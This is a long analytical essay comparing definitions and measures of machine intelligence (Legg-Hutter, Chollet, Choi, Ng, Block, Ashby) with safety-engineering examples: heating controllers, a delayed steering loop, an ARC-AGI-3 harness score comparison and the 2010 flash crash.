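Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, Υ would be a poor guide to safety. In the first version of the example, A scores 0.2 at the crossing and still comes out ahead. If it had scored 0 there, its total would have dropped by only 0.025. An environment's effect on the total shrinks quickly as the environment becomes more complex. An environment of complexity 20 has a weight of about one in a million, so an agent that fails there every time loses at most a millionth of a point.

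The weights don't depend on how often the vehicle meets an environment or how bad a failure there would be. An engineer might accept a small weight for an environment that the vehicle will hardly ever meet. But a city street full of pedestrians also gets a small weight, because it is hard to describe in a short program, and the vehicle drives there all day. Υ reflects the severity of a failure only as far as whoever wrote the rewards accounted for it.

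The appeal to Occam's razor is questionable for the same reason. An agent can use the principle to decide which hypotheses to believe before it has much evidence. Legg and Hutter want their measure to favour agents that do this, and giving simple environments more weight achieves that on average. But this does not show that someone who has to use the agent should care more about simple environments than complicated ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula.

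### Why nobody can compute it, and what people do instead

Running every program in order of length until one prints a given string is not a reliable way to find the string's complexity, because some programs run for ever and no general method can tell which ones. A tester who has waited a week for a short program can't know whether it will print the string tomorrow or never. Any program that does print the string shows that the complexity is no greater than that program's length, but there is no general way to rule out a shorter one.

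The sum itself is easier to approximate. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generate environments from programs whose bits are chosen at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Each additional bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so simple environments appear more often and the tester doesn't need to weight them separately. The agent interacts with each environment for a fixed number of cycles, and the tester averages the rewards. Legg and Veness call this average the agent's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

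Their reference machine runs a programming language with eight basic symbols, plus an instruction they added to produce random values. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, and about 90% of programs finish within this limit. They run each program twice, once with all its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

These choices make the test practical, but they also exclude most of what an engineer would want to test. A simulation of a city street needs far more than 1,000 steps per cycle, so the test would discard it. The test would also almost never generate one, since a particular 100-bit program appears about once in 10^30 draws. Legg and Veness point out that with such a simple machine, the likely environments are small abstract and logical problems, similar to the puzzles in IQ tests.

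They also consider the opposite choice, a complicated reference machine that closely resembles the real world and produces each challenge about as often as it occurs there. For driving, this would be a good traffic simulator. The resulting number would be useful to the engineer, but it would measure driving ability rather than intelligence in general.

Another approximation replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a related, computable quantity that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, grades puzzles by this measure. For example, the sequence "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m", has a complexity of 9. People have taken the test, with plausible results. Legg and Hutter consider its main shortcoming to be that the test taker only predicts symbols and never acts on anything.

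### Chollet: how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) rejects the idea of a universal scale and compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can climb mountains and swim across lakes, which early humans did not evolve to do, but cannot survive on Venus. Human minds are similarly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concludes that intelligence only has meaning relative to a stated range of tasks, which he calls its scope. He argues that for now, researchers can only sensibly assess it over the tasks that matter to humans.

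He also separates intelligence from skill. Developers can give a machine any amount of skill at a given task by programming in more knowledge or supplying more practice, so skill alone shows little about its ability to cope with anything else. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over its scope, taking into account three things: its priors, meaning what it knew at the start; its experience; and how hard it was to generalise from that experience to the tasks. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the main idea as a ratio:

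efficiency = speed of skill acquisition / (experience + prior knowledge + built-in structure)

The ratio leaves out the difficulty of generalising. If a vehicle is trained on the same streets where it is later tested, it hardly has to generalise, and Chollet would give it little credit for doing well.

His formal model describes a task and an intelligent system. The task consists of a current state, a rule that generates situations from it, a rule that scores each response and returns feedback, and a rule that updates the state. The intelligent system consists of its own state, a rule that produces "skill programs", and a rule that updates the system after feedback. A skill program receives a situation and returns a response. In Chollet's example, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games is the intelligent system, and a trained network that plays one game is a skill program.

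By this account, the driving software in a vehicle that does not learn between updates is a skill program, and intelligence is a property of the process that produced it on the developer's computers. Suppose two such processes start with the same prior knowledge and produce equally good software, one from 1,000 hours of driving and the other from 100,000. The process that needed 1,000 hours is more intelligent, but its vehicle is no safer for pedestrians. In Legg and Hutter's formula, V would be the same for both pieces of software in every environment where they behave alike, regardless of how they were produced.

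Chollet's definition is hard to apply because it requires measuring a system's priors. He wants testers to account for a system's knowledge of the world but not for its built-in ways of learning, which he considers part of its intelligence. He admits that the line between the two is subjective. He therefore proposes tasks that need only the knowledge people are probably born with, about objects, other agents, small numbers and simple geometry. He designed the ARC benchmark, a set of grid puzzles, on this principle, and its successors include ARC-AGI-3. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions more broadly whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiently, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Chollet would not object much, since he presents his definition as useful and does not claim that it is the only correct one.

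### Choi: how much a system does per bit

Kang-Sin Choi's measure examines the machine's description. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the intelligence density of a system S as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

N is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the length of its full description, including stored data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help describe the other. A logic gate, the smallest element of a computer circuit, has two possible outputs and takes about 4 bits to describe, so its density is 1/4. A table of the products of all single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is about 0.01.

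Choi is interested in how the density changes as the range of inputs grows, more than in its value. A multiplication table needs more entries for larger numbers, and its density falls towards zero, which he calls memorising. A multiplication program can handle numbers of any size without getting longer, so its density rises without limit, and he says that such a system "knows" multiplication. A circuit that adds numbers of a fixed width falls in between, because a wider circuit needs proportionally more parts and the density stays about the same. Choi does not count such a circuit as knowing addition, even though it never makes a mistake within its width.

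The distinction between memorising and generalising is useful to a safety engineer, who wants to know whether software that passed its tests will also handle scenes that were not in them. But the density doesn't measure whether the outputs are correct. A short program that copies its input can produce endless independent outputs. Choi measures correctness separately, by how well an output fits its context, and limits his argument to domains where somebody can specify what a correct output is, which nobody has yet done for the man at the kerb.

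A longer description also lowers the density. A thermostat that takes 20 bits to describe and has two outputs has a density of 0.05. A vehicle's software might take ten billion bits to describe and choose at each moment among a million combinations of steering and braking. The logarithm of a million to base 2 is about 20, so the vehicle's density would be about two billionths. Legg and Hutter had already objected to this kind of comparison in 2007, writing that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Choi replies in effect that the values depend on the chosen domain and level of description, and so mean little outside them. It is therefore unclear how an engineer could use a density of two billionths.

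### Ng: whether judges can tell the difference

Kei-Sing Ng's definition has no reward and no environment, because programs that generate pictures, for instance, do not obviously have either. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, calls intelligence the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce further examples of it. The test needs a set S of genuine examples, a set Ŝ that the system has produced, and a family F of judges, human or automatic, each of whom gives every example a mark between 0 and 1. A scoring rule σ, such as the average, summarises each judge's marks. The system passes at tolerance ε if

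|σ(marks for S) − σ(marks for Ŝ)| ≤ ε for every judge in F

For the vehicle, S might be recordings of a hundred careful drivers passing pedestrians, and Ŝ recordings of the vehicle doing the same. Suppose a driving examiner scores the drivers 0.92 on average and the vehicle 0.90, while a program that checks the distance to pedestrians scores them 0.99 and 0.91. The larger of the two differences is 0.08, so the vehicle passes at a tolerance of 0.1 but fails at 0.05. In this test, unlike in Υ, a good result from one judge cannot make up for a bad result from another.

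However, averaging one judge's marks can still hide a disaster. If the vehicle hits a pedestrian in one recording out of a thousand, that judge's average falls by at most 0.001. The tester can avoid this by making σ the lowest mark instead of the average. The test also counts any difference from the examples against the vehicle, even an improvement. If the examples come from ordinary drivers and the vehicle keeps a much safer distance than they do, the distance checker will easily tell the two apart, and the vehicle will fail.

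The definition is also very broad. A system that has memorised its answers counts as intelligent, as does one that can no longer learn, and even a species that reproduces itself. Ng treats efficient learning, Chollet's subject, as a separate ability. But he insists that intelligence is local to a concept. His example is pigeons, which could classify images of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy after 15 to 30 days of training, but can do little else that a pathologist does.

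Its main weakness is that everything depends on the choice of concept and judges. Ng suggests that useful concepts establish themselves because they meet people's needs, but this does not help two engineers who disagree about what counts as considerate driving. He also notes that judges cannot verify performance to a tolerance smaller than their own error rate. An examiner who misjudges 5% of recordings, for example, cannot confirm that a vehicle meets a 1% tolerance.

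### One vehicle on one set of streets

An engineer who has to approve an automated vehicle for daytime use in one city needs to know how it behaves on those streets. Chollet's measure could help her estimate how much new driving data the developer will need before the vehicle can work in a second city, but it would not help her decide whether the present software is ready for the first. She could use Choi's distinction to identify software that had merely stored the scenes it trained on, though she would still have to check that its responses to new scenes were right. Ng's test would show how closely the vehicle's driving matches examples she has chosen, as far as her judges can tell.

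Legg and Hutter's formula becomes much simpler in the engineer's case. With only one environment, the weight 2^(−K) is the same for every vehicle, so neither complexity nor the choice of reference machine affects the ranking. Only V remains, the expected reward on those streets. She can estimate it from trial drives, though the open environment makes this difficult. But V is only as good as the rewards, and she has to write these herself, expressing Albus's criterion of success as numbers.

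Suppose she gives 0.9 points for a journey without a collision and 0.1 for arriving on time. One vehicle is always on time but has a collision on one journey in a thousand, so its expected reward is 0.9991. Another never has a collision but is late on one journey in fifty, so its expected reward is 0.998, and it ranks below the vehicle that has collisions. If she gave 0.96 points for avoiding collisions and 0.04 for punctuality, the ranking would be reversed. She could also leave collisions out of the sum and set a separate limit on how often they may happen, as civil aviation does for catastrophic failures.

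## Does intelligence lie in behaviour, in mechanism or in the match with an environment?

Legg and Hutter's formula gives the same score to any two machines that always behave alike, whatever is inside them. Lemmon, on the 1993 task force, thought that engineers sometimes have to look inside. If intelligence lies in behaviour, watching a machine is in principle enough to test it, but if it depends on the mechanism, somebody has to inspect that too. Other engineers treat intelligence as a relation between a machine and its environment, in which case testing the machine on its own may miss it altogether.

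### Behaviour that is appropriate often enough

In *Intelligent Behaviour*, the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2022) looks for a notion of intelligence that psychologists, animal researchers and AI researchers can share. He sets five conditions for it. It should not favour any species, including humans. It should not favour living things over machines or the reverse, and it should leave open which mechanisms can produce intelligence. It should explain something that the related notions of cognition and rationality do not. It should also stay reasonably close to the way scientists already use the word.

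A notion of intelligence that is neutral about species, origin and mechanism can refer to little except behaviour. Coelho Mollo therefore calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is, "often enough", general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. Behaviour is general if it is appropriate in a variety of circumstances, and flexible if it changes appropriately when the circumstances are new or uncertain. It is goal-directed if it is appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has, and adaptive if it changes appropriately in response to the system's earlier interactions with the world.

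He means the four features more as symptoms than as a strict definition, and "often enough" excludes systems that show them once or twice by luck. The thermostat shows few of them, since it responds to 19°C the same way whatever happened the day before. The automated vehicle is a borderline case. It copes with many different streets, but driving may count as a single kind of task, and until its next software update the vehicle will handle tomorrow's crossing the same way it handled today's.

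Generality and flexibility come in degrees, so one could call nearly every system intelligent, most of them only slightly, as Albus did with the thermostat. Coelho Mollo prefers a threshold, though a vague one. Cognition in a broad sense may already include bacteria and plants, and calling them slightly intelligent as well would add nothing. He would set the threshold wherever it makes the word "intelligence" most useful to researchers. That is sensible for deciding what to study, but a tester needs a more precise threshold. All four features also contain the word "appropriate", so somebody still has to supply the success criterion, as with Albus.

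### Block's talking machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that no behaviour, however good, is sufficient for intelligence. He starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Suppose programmers give the machine a list of every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

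The machine would pass the test, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, he credits the programmer who thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. Lemmon argued similarly about the controller whose designer had supplied the label "TOO HOT".

Block claims only that some mechanisms, such as looking up every answer, rule out intelligence. He does not require intelligent machines to resemble people inside. He argues that if Martians wrote books and held conversations as well as humans do, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. He admits he cannot say much about the "richness" a lookup machine lacks, though it may involve applying general principles of learning and problem solving. His argument gives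 engineers a reason to distrust lookup tables but no test for other mechanisms.

Another objection is that nobody could build the machine. If about 10^15 twenty-word English sentences make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Coelho Mollo instead offers a working description of systems that exist or realistically could, and he expects it to fail in contrived cases.

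That is a good defence against the complete table, but incomplete tables are easy to build.

### Two heating controllers

Suppose an engineer tests two controllers meant to warm a room towards 20°C. Both read the temperature in steps of 0.1 degrees and set the heater's power. The feedback controller calculates

u = (20 − T)/10, limited to the range from 0 to 1

where T is the temperature and u is the fraction of full power. The table controller contains a list of 100 temperatures, from 10.1°C to 20.0°C, with a power for each that its programmer copied from the feedback controller. For any other reading, the programmer made it switch the heater off.

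The engineer tries all 100 temperatures and finds no difference between the controllers. Both give 99% power at 10.1°C, 50% at 15°C and none at 20°C. Then, in January, a long power cut lets the room cool to 10.0°C before the electricity comes back. The feedback controller turns the heater to full power. The table controller has no entry for that temperature and leaves the heater off, so the room keeps cooling and the pipes may freeze.

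This doesn't prove that Block is right about intelligence. His machine would reply sensibly to everything, while the table controller behaves badly in a situation the engineer had not tried. Someone who thinks only behaviour matters can say that the two controllers always differed in what they would do, and that the engineer had not yet seen the difference. But the engineer needs to know before the power cut what each controller would do, and her 100 results are identical for both, so no calculation from those results alone can favour one over the other.

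Statistics do not solve the problem. If the 100 tests were a random sample of the conditions in which people use the heating, 100 successes would give the same 95% confidence for each of the two controllers that it fails less than about 3% of the time. That figure would not apply to a period whose conditions differ from those in the sample, such as the hours after a long power cut.

The engineer can get the missing evidence by looking inside the controllers. She can use the formula to calculate the feedback controller's response to any reading, and she can see that the table has no entry for 10.0°C. However, a rule is not always safer than a table. If a broken sensor reports −40°C, the feedback controller will run the heater at full power for as long as the fault lasts, while the table controller will switch it off. The engineer can predict these responses from the mechanisms, but she still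 has to decide which ones are acceptable.

She could also have tested a few hundred more temperatures, but the vehicle can't be tested so thoroughly. Suppose ten quantities describe a street scene, such as the vehicle's speed and its distance from the nearest pedestrian, and each can take 100 values. That makes 10^20 possible scenes, and testing a million of them every second would take about three million years. There are too many possibilities to test the vehicle completely, just as there are too many to build Block's machine. A developer who keeps adjusting the driving software until it passes a fixed set of recorded scenes may end up with something close to the table controller, which is what Choi calls memorising. This will be harder to notice in the vehicle, because its software typically contains millions of learned numbers and no short formula that an engineer can read.

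### From ability to action

Inspecting a mechanism is useful only if somebody can explain how it leads to behaviour. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) argues that definitions of intelligence rarely explain this. He asks how the general ability behind IQ scores would help someone survive on a desert island, and how an ability to adapt determines the next move in a game of chess. An agent can satisfy a definition based on efficient learning without ever using what it has learned. Definitions based on adaptation or reward cover the outcome, but not how the agent arrived at it.

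Chen proposes that intelligence is "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". A weather-forecasting program predicts but does nothing with its forecasts, so it is not intelligent by this definition. To benefit, an agent also has to think of possible actions and evaluate the situations they would lead to.

This explains how an agent selects an action, but Albus had already given much the same explanation with his world model and value judgment, so the complaint is less fair to him than to most of the others. The proposal also does not distinguish the two heating controllers, since presumably neither predicts anything. It leaves open what counts as a benefit, which Chen accepts is partly subjective. In his example, an animal licking its wound looks intelligent only to an observer who believes that licking helps.

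Coelho Mollo holds that researchers first identify a system as intelligent from its behaviour, and that explaining the behaviour is a separate, later task. For very general and flexible behaviour, he finds it plausible that the system stores information in pieces that it can reuse and combine, roughly as people combine words into sentences. For example, a vehicle with separate representations of "child" and "scooter" might cope with a child on a scooter even if it had never encountered one. Simpler, map-like structures may be enough for behaviour such as finding a route. He considers any such explanation partial, because what a system can do also depends on its body and on things outside it, such as landmarks and social conventions.

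Deciding how much to count as part of the system is difficult. Chen imagines a person sitting inside a robot with superhuman strength and precision. Together they can solve more problems than the person alone, but he thinks they are no more intelligent, because the same mind is in control. He counts this against definitions based on problem solving. A safety engineer would still have to assess the combination, because the robot's strength determines how badly it could injure someone.

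### Intelligence as a relation

Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, consider what engineers should do if intelligence is a property of the relation between a system and its environment. They largely assume this rather than prove it, but it is somewhat plausible. Software that drives well in one city may drive badly in another where people cross the road differently, even though the software is unchanged. On the relational view, the software has no single amount of intelligence independent of its environment.

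This view conflicts with how engineers usually build systems. They divide the outcome they want into functions for separate parts, specify and test each part, and then assemble them. They expect the whole to work if the parts and their connections work. Cody and colleagues argue that this method relies on keeping a part's inputs separate from its outputs. But an AI system often changes its environment, and the changed environment then supplies its next inputs.

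Suppose a developer tests braking software by playing it recordings of pedestrians crossing the road. A recorded pedestrian takes the same steps whether the software brakes or not. On the street, a pedestrian may step out because the vehicle has slowed down, or jump back because it hasn't. The software could respond correctly to every recording and still cause a situation that none of them contains.

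The functional requirements for a neural network, such as how each layer passes numbers to the next, are nearly the same across many products, but the outcomes people need from those products vary widely. A vehicle's network can meet all these requirements even if the vehicle doesn't stop for pedestrians.

Cody and colleagues propose dividing a system into a core, which stays the same between two moments, and a periphery, which changes. They base this on the law of requisite variety, under which, roughly, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. In a neural network, their core includes the procedures for passing information between layers and for correcting errors during training. Their periphery includes the training data and the parameters, which are the numbers learned from that data. Engineers can still specify and test the core one part at a time,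 but they cannot do this with the periphery.

The argument about inputs and outputs is too strong. The thermostat and its room also form a feedback loop, and control engineers have long designed such loops from separate parts. They can do so because an equation predicts fairly well how the room will respond, but nobody has an equally good equation for pedestrians. Decomposition fails when engineers lack a reliable model of the environment, and feedback alone need not cause trouble. Cody and colleagues accept that the traditional method works for simple systems, whose outcomes follow easily from their inputs and outputs.

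The division into core and periphery also fits their example awkwardly. The parameters of a vehicle's network may stay the same for months between updates. Taken literally, the definition puts them in the core during that time, although no engineer could write a separate requirement for each one.

### One model, two scores

The choice of boundary can greatly change a test result. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

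A harness is the software that connects a model to its task. Here, it sends the model a description of the screen, passes the model's move to the game, and determines what the model receives from earlier moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue from its earlier work.

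The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it answers. The table shows three of the six settings that ARC Prize tried.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The technology news site TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness.

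OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the older messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra suggest a similar effect.

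ARC Prize measured two systems that contained the same model, so it is misleading to ask which score is Astra's real one. A behavioural definition cannot settle which system to call Astra, because somebody first has to decide whose behaviour to observe. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with its developer's own memory-management tools. Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness, a mistake TNW acknowledges it also made. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

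The people who provided the human baseline could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and nobody would think it fair to erase a person's memory after every turn. But a person's memory comes with the person, while a company can replace a harness without changing the model, so one could argue that only the standard harness measures the model's own ability. A buyer comparing models as components has good reason to use it. A company about to release an agent should test it with the harness its customers will use.

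In the Tempe accident, the vehicle's software lost the history of the woman's movement whenever it relabelled her. A test of how well the software labelled single images would not have revealed this. The engineer therefore has to test the network that labels the images together with whatever stores earlier observations, and test again if the developer changes that storage, even if the network stays the same.

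## How does a changing environment alter what counts as intelligent behaviour?

Astra's score depended on what its harness passed on from earlier moves. A far simpler machine can also succeed in one environment and fail in another, and a single late measurement is enough to cause the failure.

### The same rule with and without a delay

Suppose an automated vehicle has been driving 1 metre to the right of the centre of its lane. At regular intervals, its steering controller measures the distance from the centre and moves the vehicle back by k times that distance. Leaving out everything else about steering, the rule is

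x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t)

Here x(t) is the distance at step t, positive to the right. If k is 1, the error disappears in one step.

Now suppose the camera's images take one step to process, so that the controller always works from the previous distance:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

With k = 1, the first correction still brings the vehicle exactly to the centre. But the controller's latest measurement is still 1 metre, so it moves the vehicle another metre left. The vehicle repeats the positions 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 for ever. The table shows its position in metres for three values of k.

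| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, no delay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k = 1, delay | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 1.5, no delay | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| k = 1.5, delay | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −1.25 | 1.75 | 3.63 | 1 |
| k = 0.25, no delay | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| k = 0.25, delay | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

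With k = 1.5 and no delay, the vehicle overshoots a little and settles. With the delay, it is more than 3.6 metres off by the fifth step, about the width of a lane, and later swings are larger. This happens because solutions of the delayed equation grow or shrink like powers of z, where z² − z + k = 0. For any k above 1/4, both roots have size √k, so the swings die out if k is below 1, stay the same size if k is 1, and grow if k is above 1.

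The cautious rule, k = 0.25, does better with the delay than without it. While the vehicle is returning to the centre, the old measurement is larger than the current distance, so the corrections are larger too. Although k = 1 is the best possible choice when there is no delay, the delay makes k = 0.25 much better than k = 1. An engineer therefore needs to know how old the measurement is and how the vehicle responds to steering before she can say whether "move back by the whole measured distance" is an appropriate action in Albus's sense.

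### How many responses are enough

A controller can also fail because it has too few different responses. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out a limit that applies to any controller. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) presents it as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, D, stands for the disturbances and chooses a row. The other, R, stands for the regulator, sees that row, and chooses a column. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome.

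Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if R always makes the same move, every change in the disturbance changes the outcome. Suppose there are 12 disturbances and 4 responses. Each outcome can then appear at most four times in the table, once per column, so R can produce it for at most four of the disturbances. Across all 12 disturbances, R therefore cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 12/4 = 3. This limit is the law of requisite variety. On a logarithmic scale, the division becomes a subtraction, so 3.58 bits of disturbance minus 2 bits of response leaves at least 1.58 bits of variation in the outcome.

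The law gives only the minimum number of outcomes, and R may leave many more if the table is unfavourable. It also concerns only the number of outcomes, so all three could be bad. Ashby points out that no new device could overturn the law, because it describes how symbols can be arranged in a table. The engineer must check whether her problem fits the assumption.

A house thermostat has only two responses, on and off, yet it copes with far more than two kinds of weather. This is partly because it responds repeatedly. If it set the heating to on or off once a minute, there would be 2^60 possible sequences of settings in an hour, so the number of responses depends on the period over which the engineer counts. It is also because many disturbances lead to room temperatures that nobody minds.

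Ashby extends the law to cover this second case. If each outcome may appear three times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes for 12 disturbances and 4 responses falls from 3 to 1. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this kind of passive protection buffering. Ashby's example is a tortoise, whose shell reduces various bites and blows to the same negligible effect. A fencer without armour, by contrast, has to watch each thrust and choose a suitable parry.

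A vehicle can avoid hitting pedestrians by keeping a buffer or by varying its behaviour. If it approaches a crossing at 10 km/h, it can stop within about 2 metres, so braking is enough for almost anything a pedestrian might do. At 50 km/h, it has to predict who will step out and choose among several manoeuvres. Some definitions would count this more varied behaviour as a sign of intelligence, but the faster vehicle needs it only because its speed has removed the buffer.

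### What the good regulator theorem proves

Fourteen years later, Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant asked what the best regulator must be like. The theorem they proved in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is much weaker than the claim people often take it to support, that any machine that controls its surroundings well must contain an internal simulation of them.

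In the proof, the system's states occur with fixed probabilities. The regulator chooses a response to each state, possibly at random. The state and the response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy is the measure of uncertainty that Saridis also used.

In each state, every response that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. If some responses led to outcome A and others to outcome B, the regulator could choose whichever outcome is more common overall more often. That would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower their entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. A designer can therefore keep one response for each state and delete the rest without making the regulator any worse. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state, which Conant and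 Ashby call a model of the system.

In this sense, even the heating controller with a list of 100 temperatures contains a model, because the list gives one power level for each temperature. The rule may also assign the same response to every state. If stopping at the crossing always led to the same outcome, a vehicle that always stopped would be optimal and would need no information about pedestrians.

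Low entropy does not guarantee success either. A vehicle that hit every pedestrian would have an entropy of zero, lower than the 0.33 of a vehicle that passed 90% safely and hit the other 10%. Conant and Ashby also mention judging an outcome by whether it belongs to a set of good ones, but their proof relies on entropy.

Conant and Ashby acknowledge that more complicated regulators can be optimal without being models, but they conclude that an efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment. This doesn't follow, because their good regulator theorem describes a finished regulator and doesn't address how anything could learn to be one.

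The proof also allows the response to depend on the system's present state, which the steering controller with the slow camera can't observe. With a model in the ordinary sense, the controller could calculate where the vehicle is now by adding its last correction to the old measurement. With k = 1, it would then bring the vehicle back in one step, as it did without the delay.

But the calculation is right only for that delay. If an engineer fits a faster camera without changing the software, the new measurements already include the last correction, so the controller counts it twice. The vehicle's distance from the centre becomes 1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and then 5 metres, on alternating sides after the second step. The faster camera made steering easier, but the vehicle leaves the road because its model still describes the old one. Conant and Ashby make the related point that when a system's statistics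 change slowly, the best regulator's rule has to change with them.

### A machine that changed its own connections

Ashby had already built a machine that could change its rule. His homeostat, completed in 1948, had four identical electrical units. Each had a pivoted magnet whose position determined the current the unit sent to the others. The currents it received from them pushed the magnet one way or the other. With some connections the four magnets settled near the middle of their range, and with others they drove one another to the limits.

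Each unit also had a switch with 25 positions, which determined how strongly and in which direction incoming current pushed its magnet. Ashby had chosen the effect of each position at random. The switch moved to its next position only when the magnet went outside its limits, and the switching continued until all four magnets stayed within their limits. The four switches had 25^4, or 390,625, combinations of settings.

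Ashby could reverse one of the homeostat's connections while it was running, so that a current that had been steadying a magnet now pushed it further out. The homeostat would swing about and switch to other settings, usually reaching one that worked, an ability Ashby called ultrastability. An ordinary thermostat keeps the same rule for correcting the temperature even if someone moves its sensor above the radiator, whereas the homeostat replaced its rule when the rule stopped working. This makes the homeostat a reasonable candidate for alternative B on the 1993 task force's list, a system that organises its own controller by an internal principle.

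The homeostat's method has limits. If one setting in a hundred were stable and the switch moved every three seconds, the search would take five minutes on average. This might be acceptable for heating, but if the environment changed every two minutes, the machine would usually still be searching when the next change came. The homeostat also changed its settings only after a failure, which is unacceptable for a vehicle when the failure could be hitting a pedestrian. It also stopped searching once it could stay within bounds, even if a better setting existed. If the steering controller changed its rule only when the vehicle was more than 1.5 metres off centre, the vehicle could weave a metre to each side indefinitely.

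### The market crash of 6 May 2010

When Ashby reversed a connection, he was not responding to anything the homeostat had done. In a financial market, much of a machine's environment consists of other traders and their machines, which respond to what it does. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints most of its summary.

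Worries about European debt had already unsettled the market. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, and the fund wanted to protect its share portfolio against a fall. Its selling program aimed for 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Benefits Canada's *Do We Really Need the Speed?* quotes the reasoning behind such a rule. In normal markets, traders expect a sale to move the price less if they limit it to a small share of the volume, because high volume usually means plenty of buyers.

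Many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very rapidly and seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts. Once these firms had accumulated about 3,300, they sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. As volume rose, the selling program sold faster, because its rule took only volume into account. With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders then traded contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Volume was high even though hardly anyone wanted to keep what they bought. The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

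A simplified calculation shows how the rule depends on the other traders. Suppose they trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves whatever the program does, and each contract the program sells adds n contracts to the volume, including the sale itself. If s(t) is the number the program sells in minute t, then

s(t+1) = 0.09·(10,000 + n·s(t))

If everyone who buys from the program keeps the contracts, n is 1 and the program's sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. If the buyers pass each contract on five more times, n is 6 and sales settle at nearly 2,000 a minute. If n is 12, sales keep growing by more than 8% every minute. The calculation leaves out prices and the fact that the real sale ended at 75,000 contracts, but it shows that the fund could not have worked out from the 9% rule alone how fast it would be selling.

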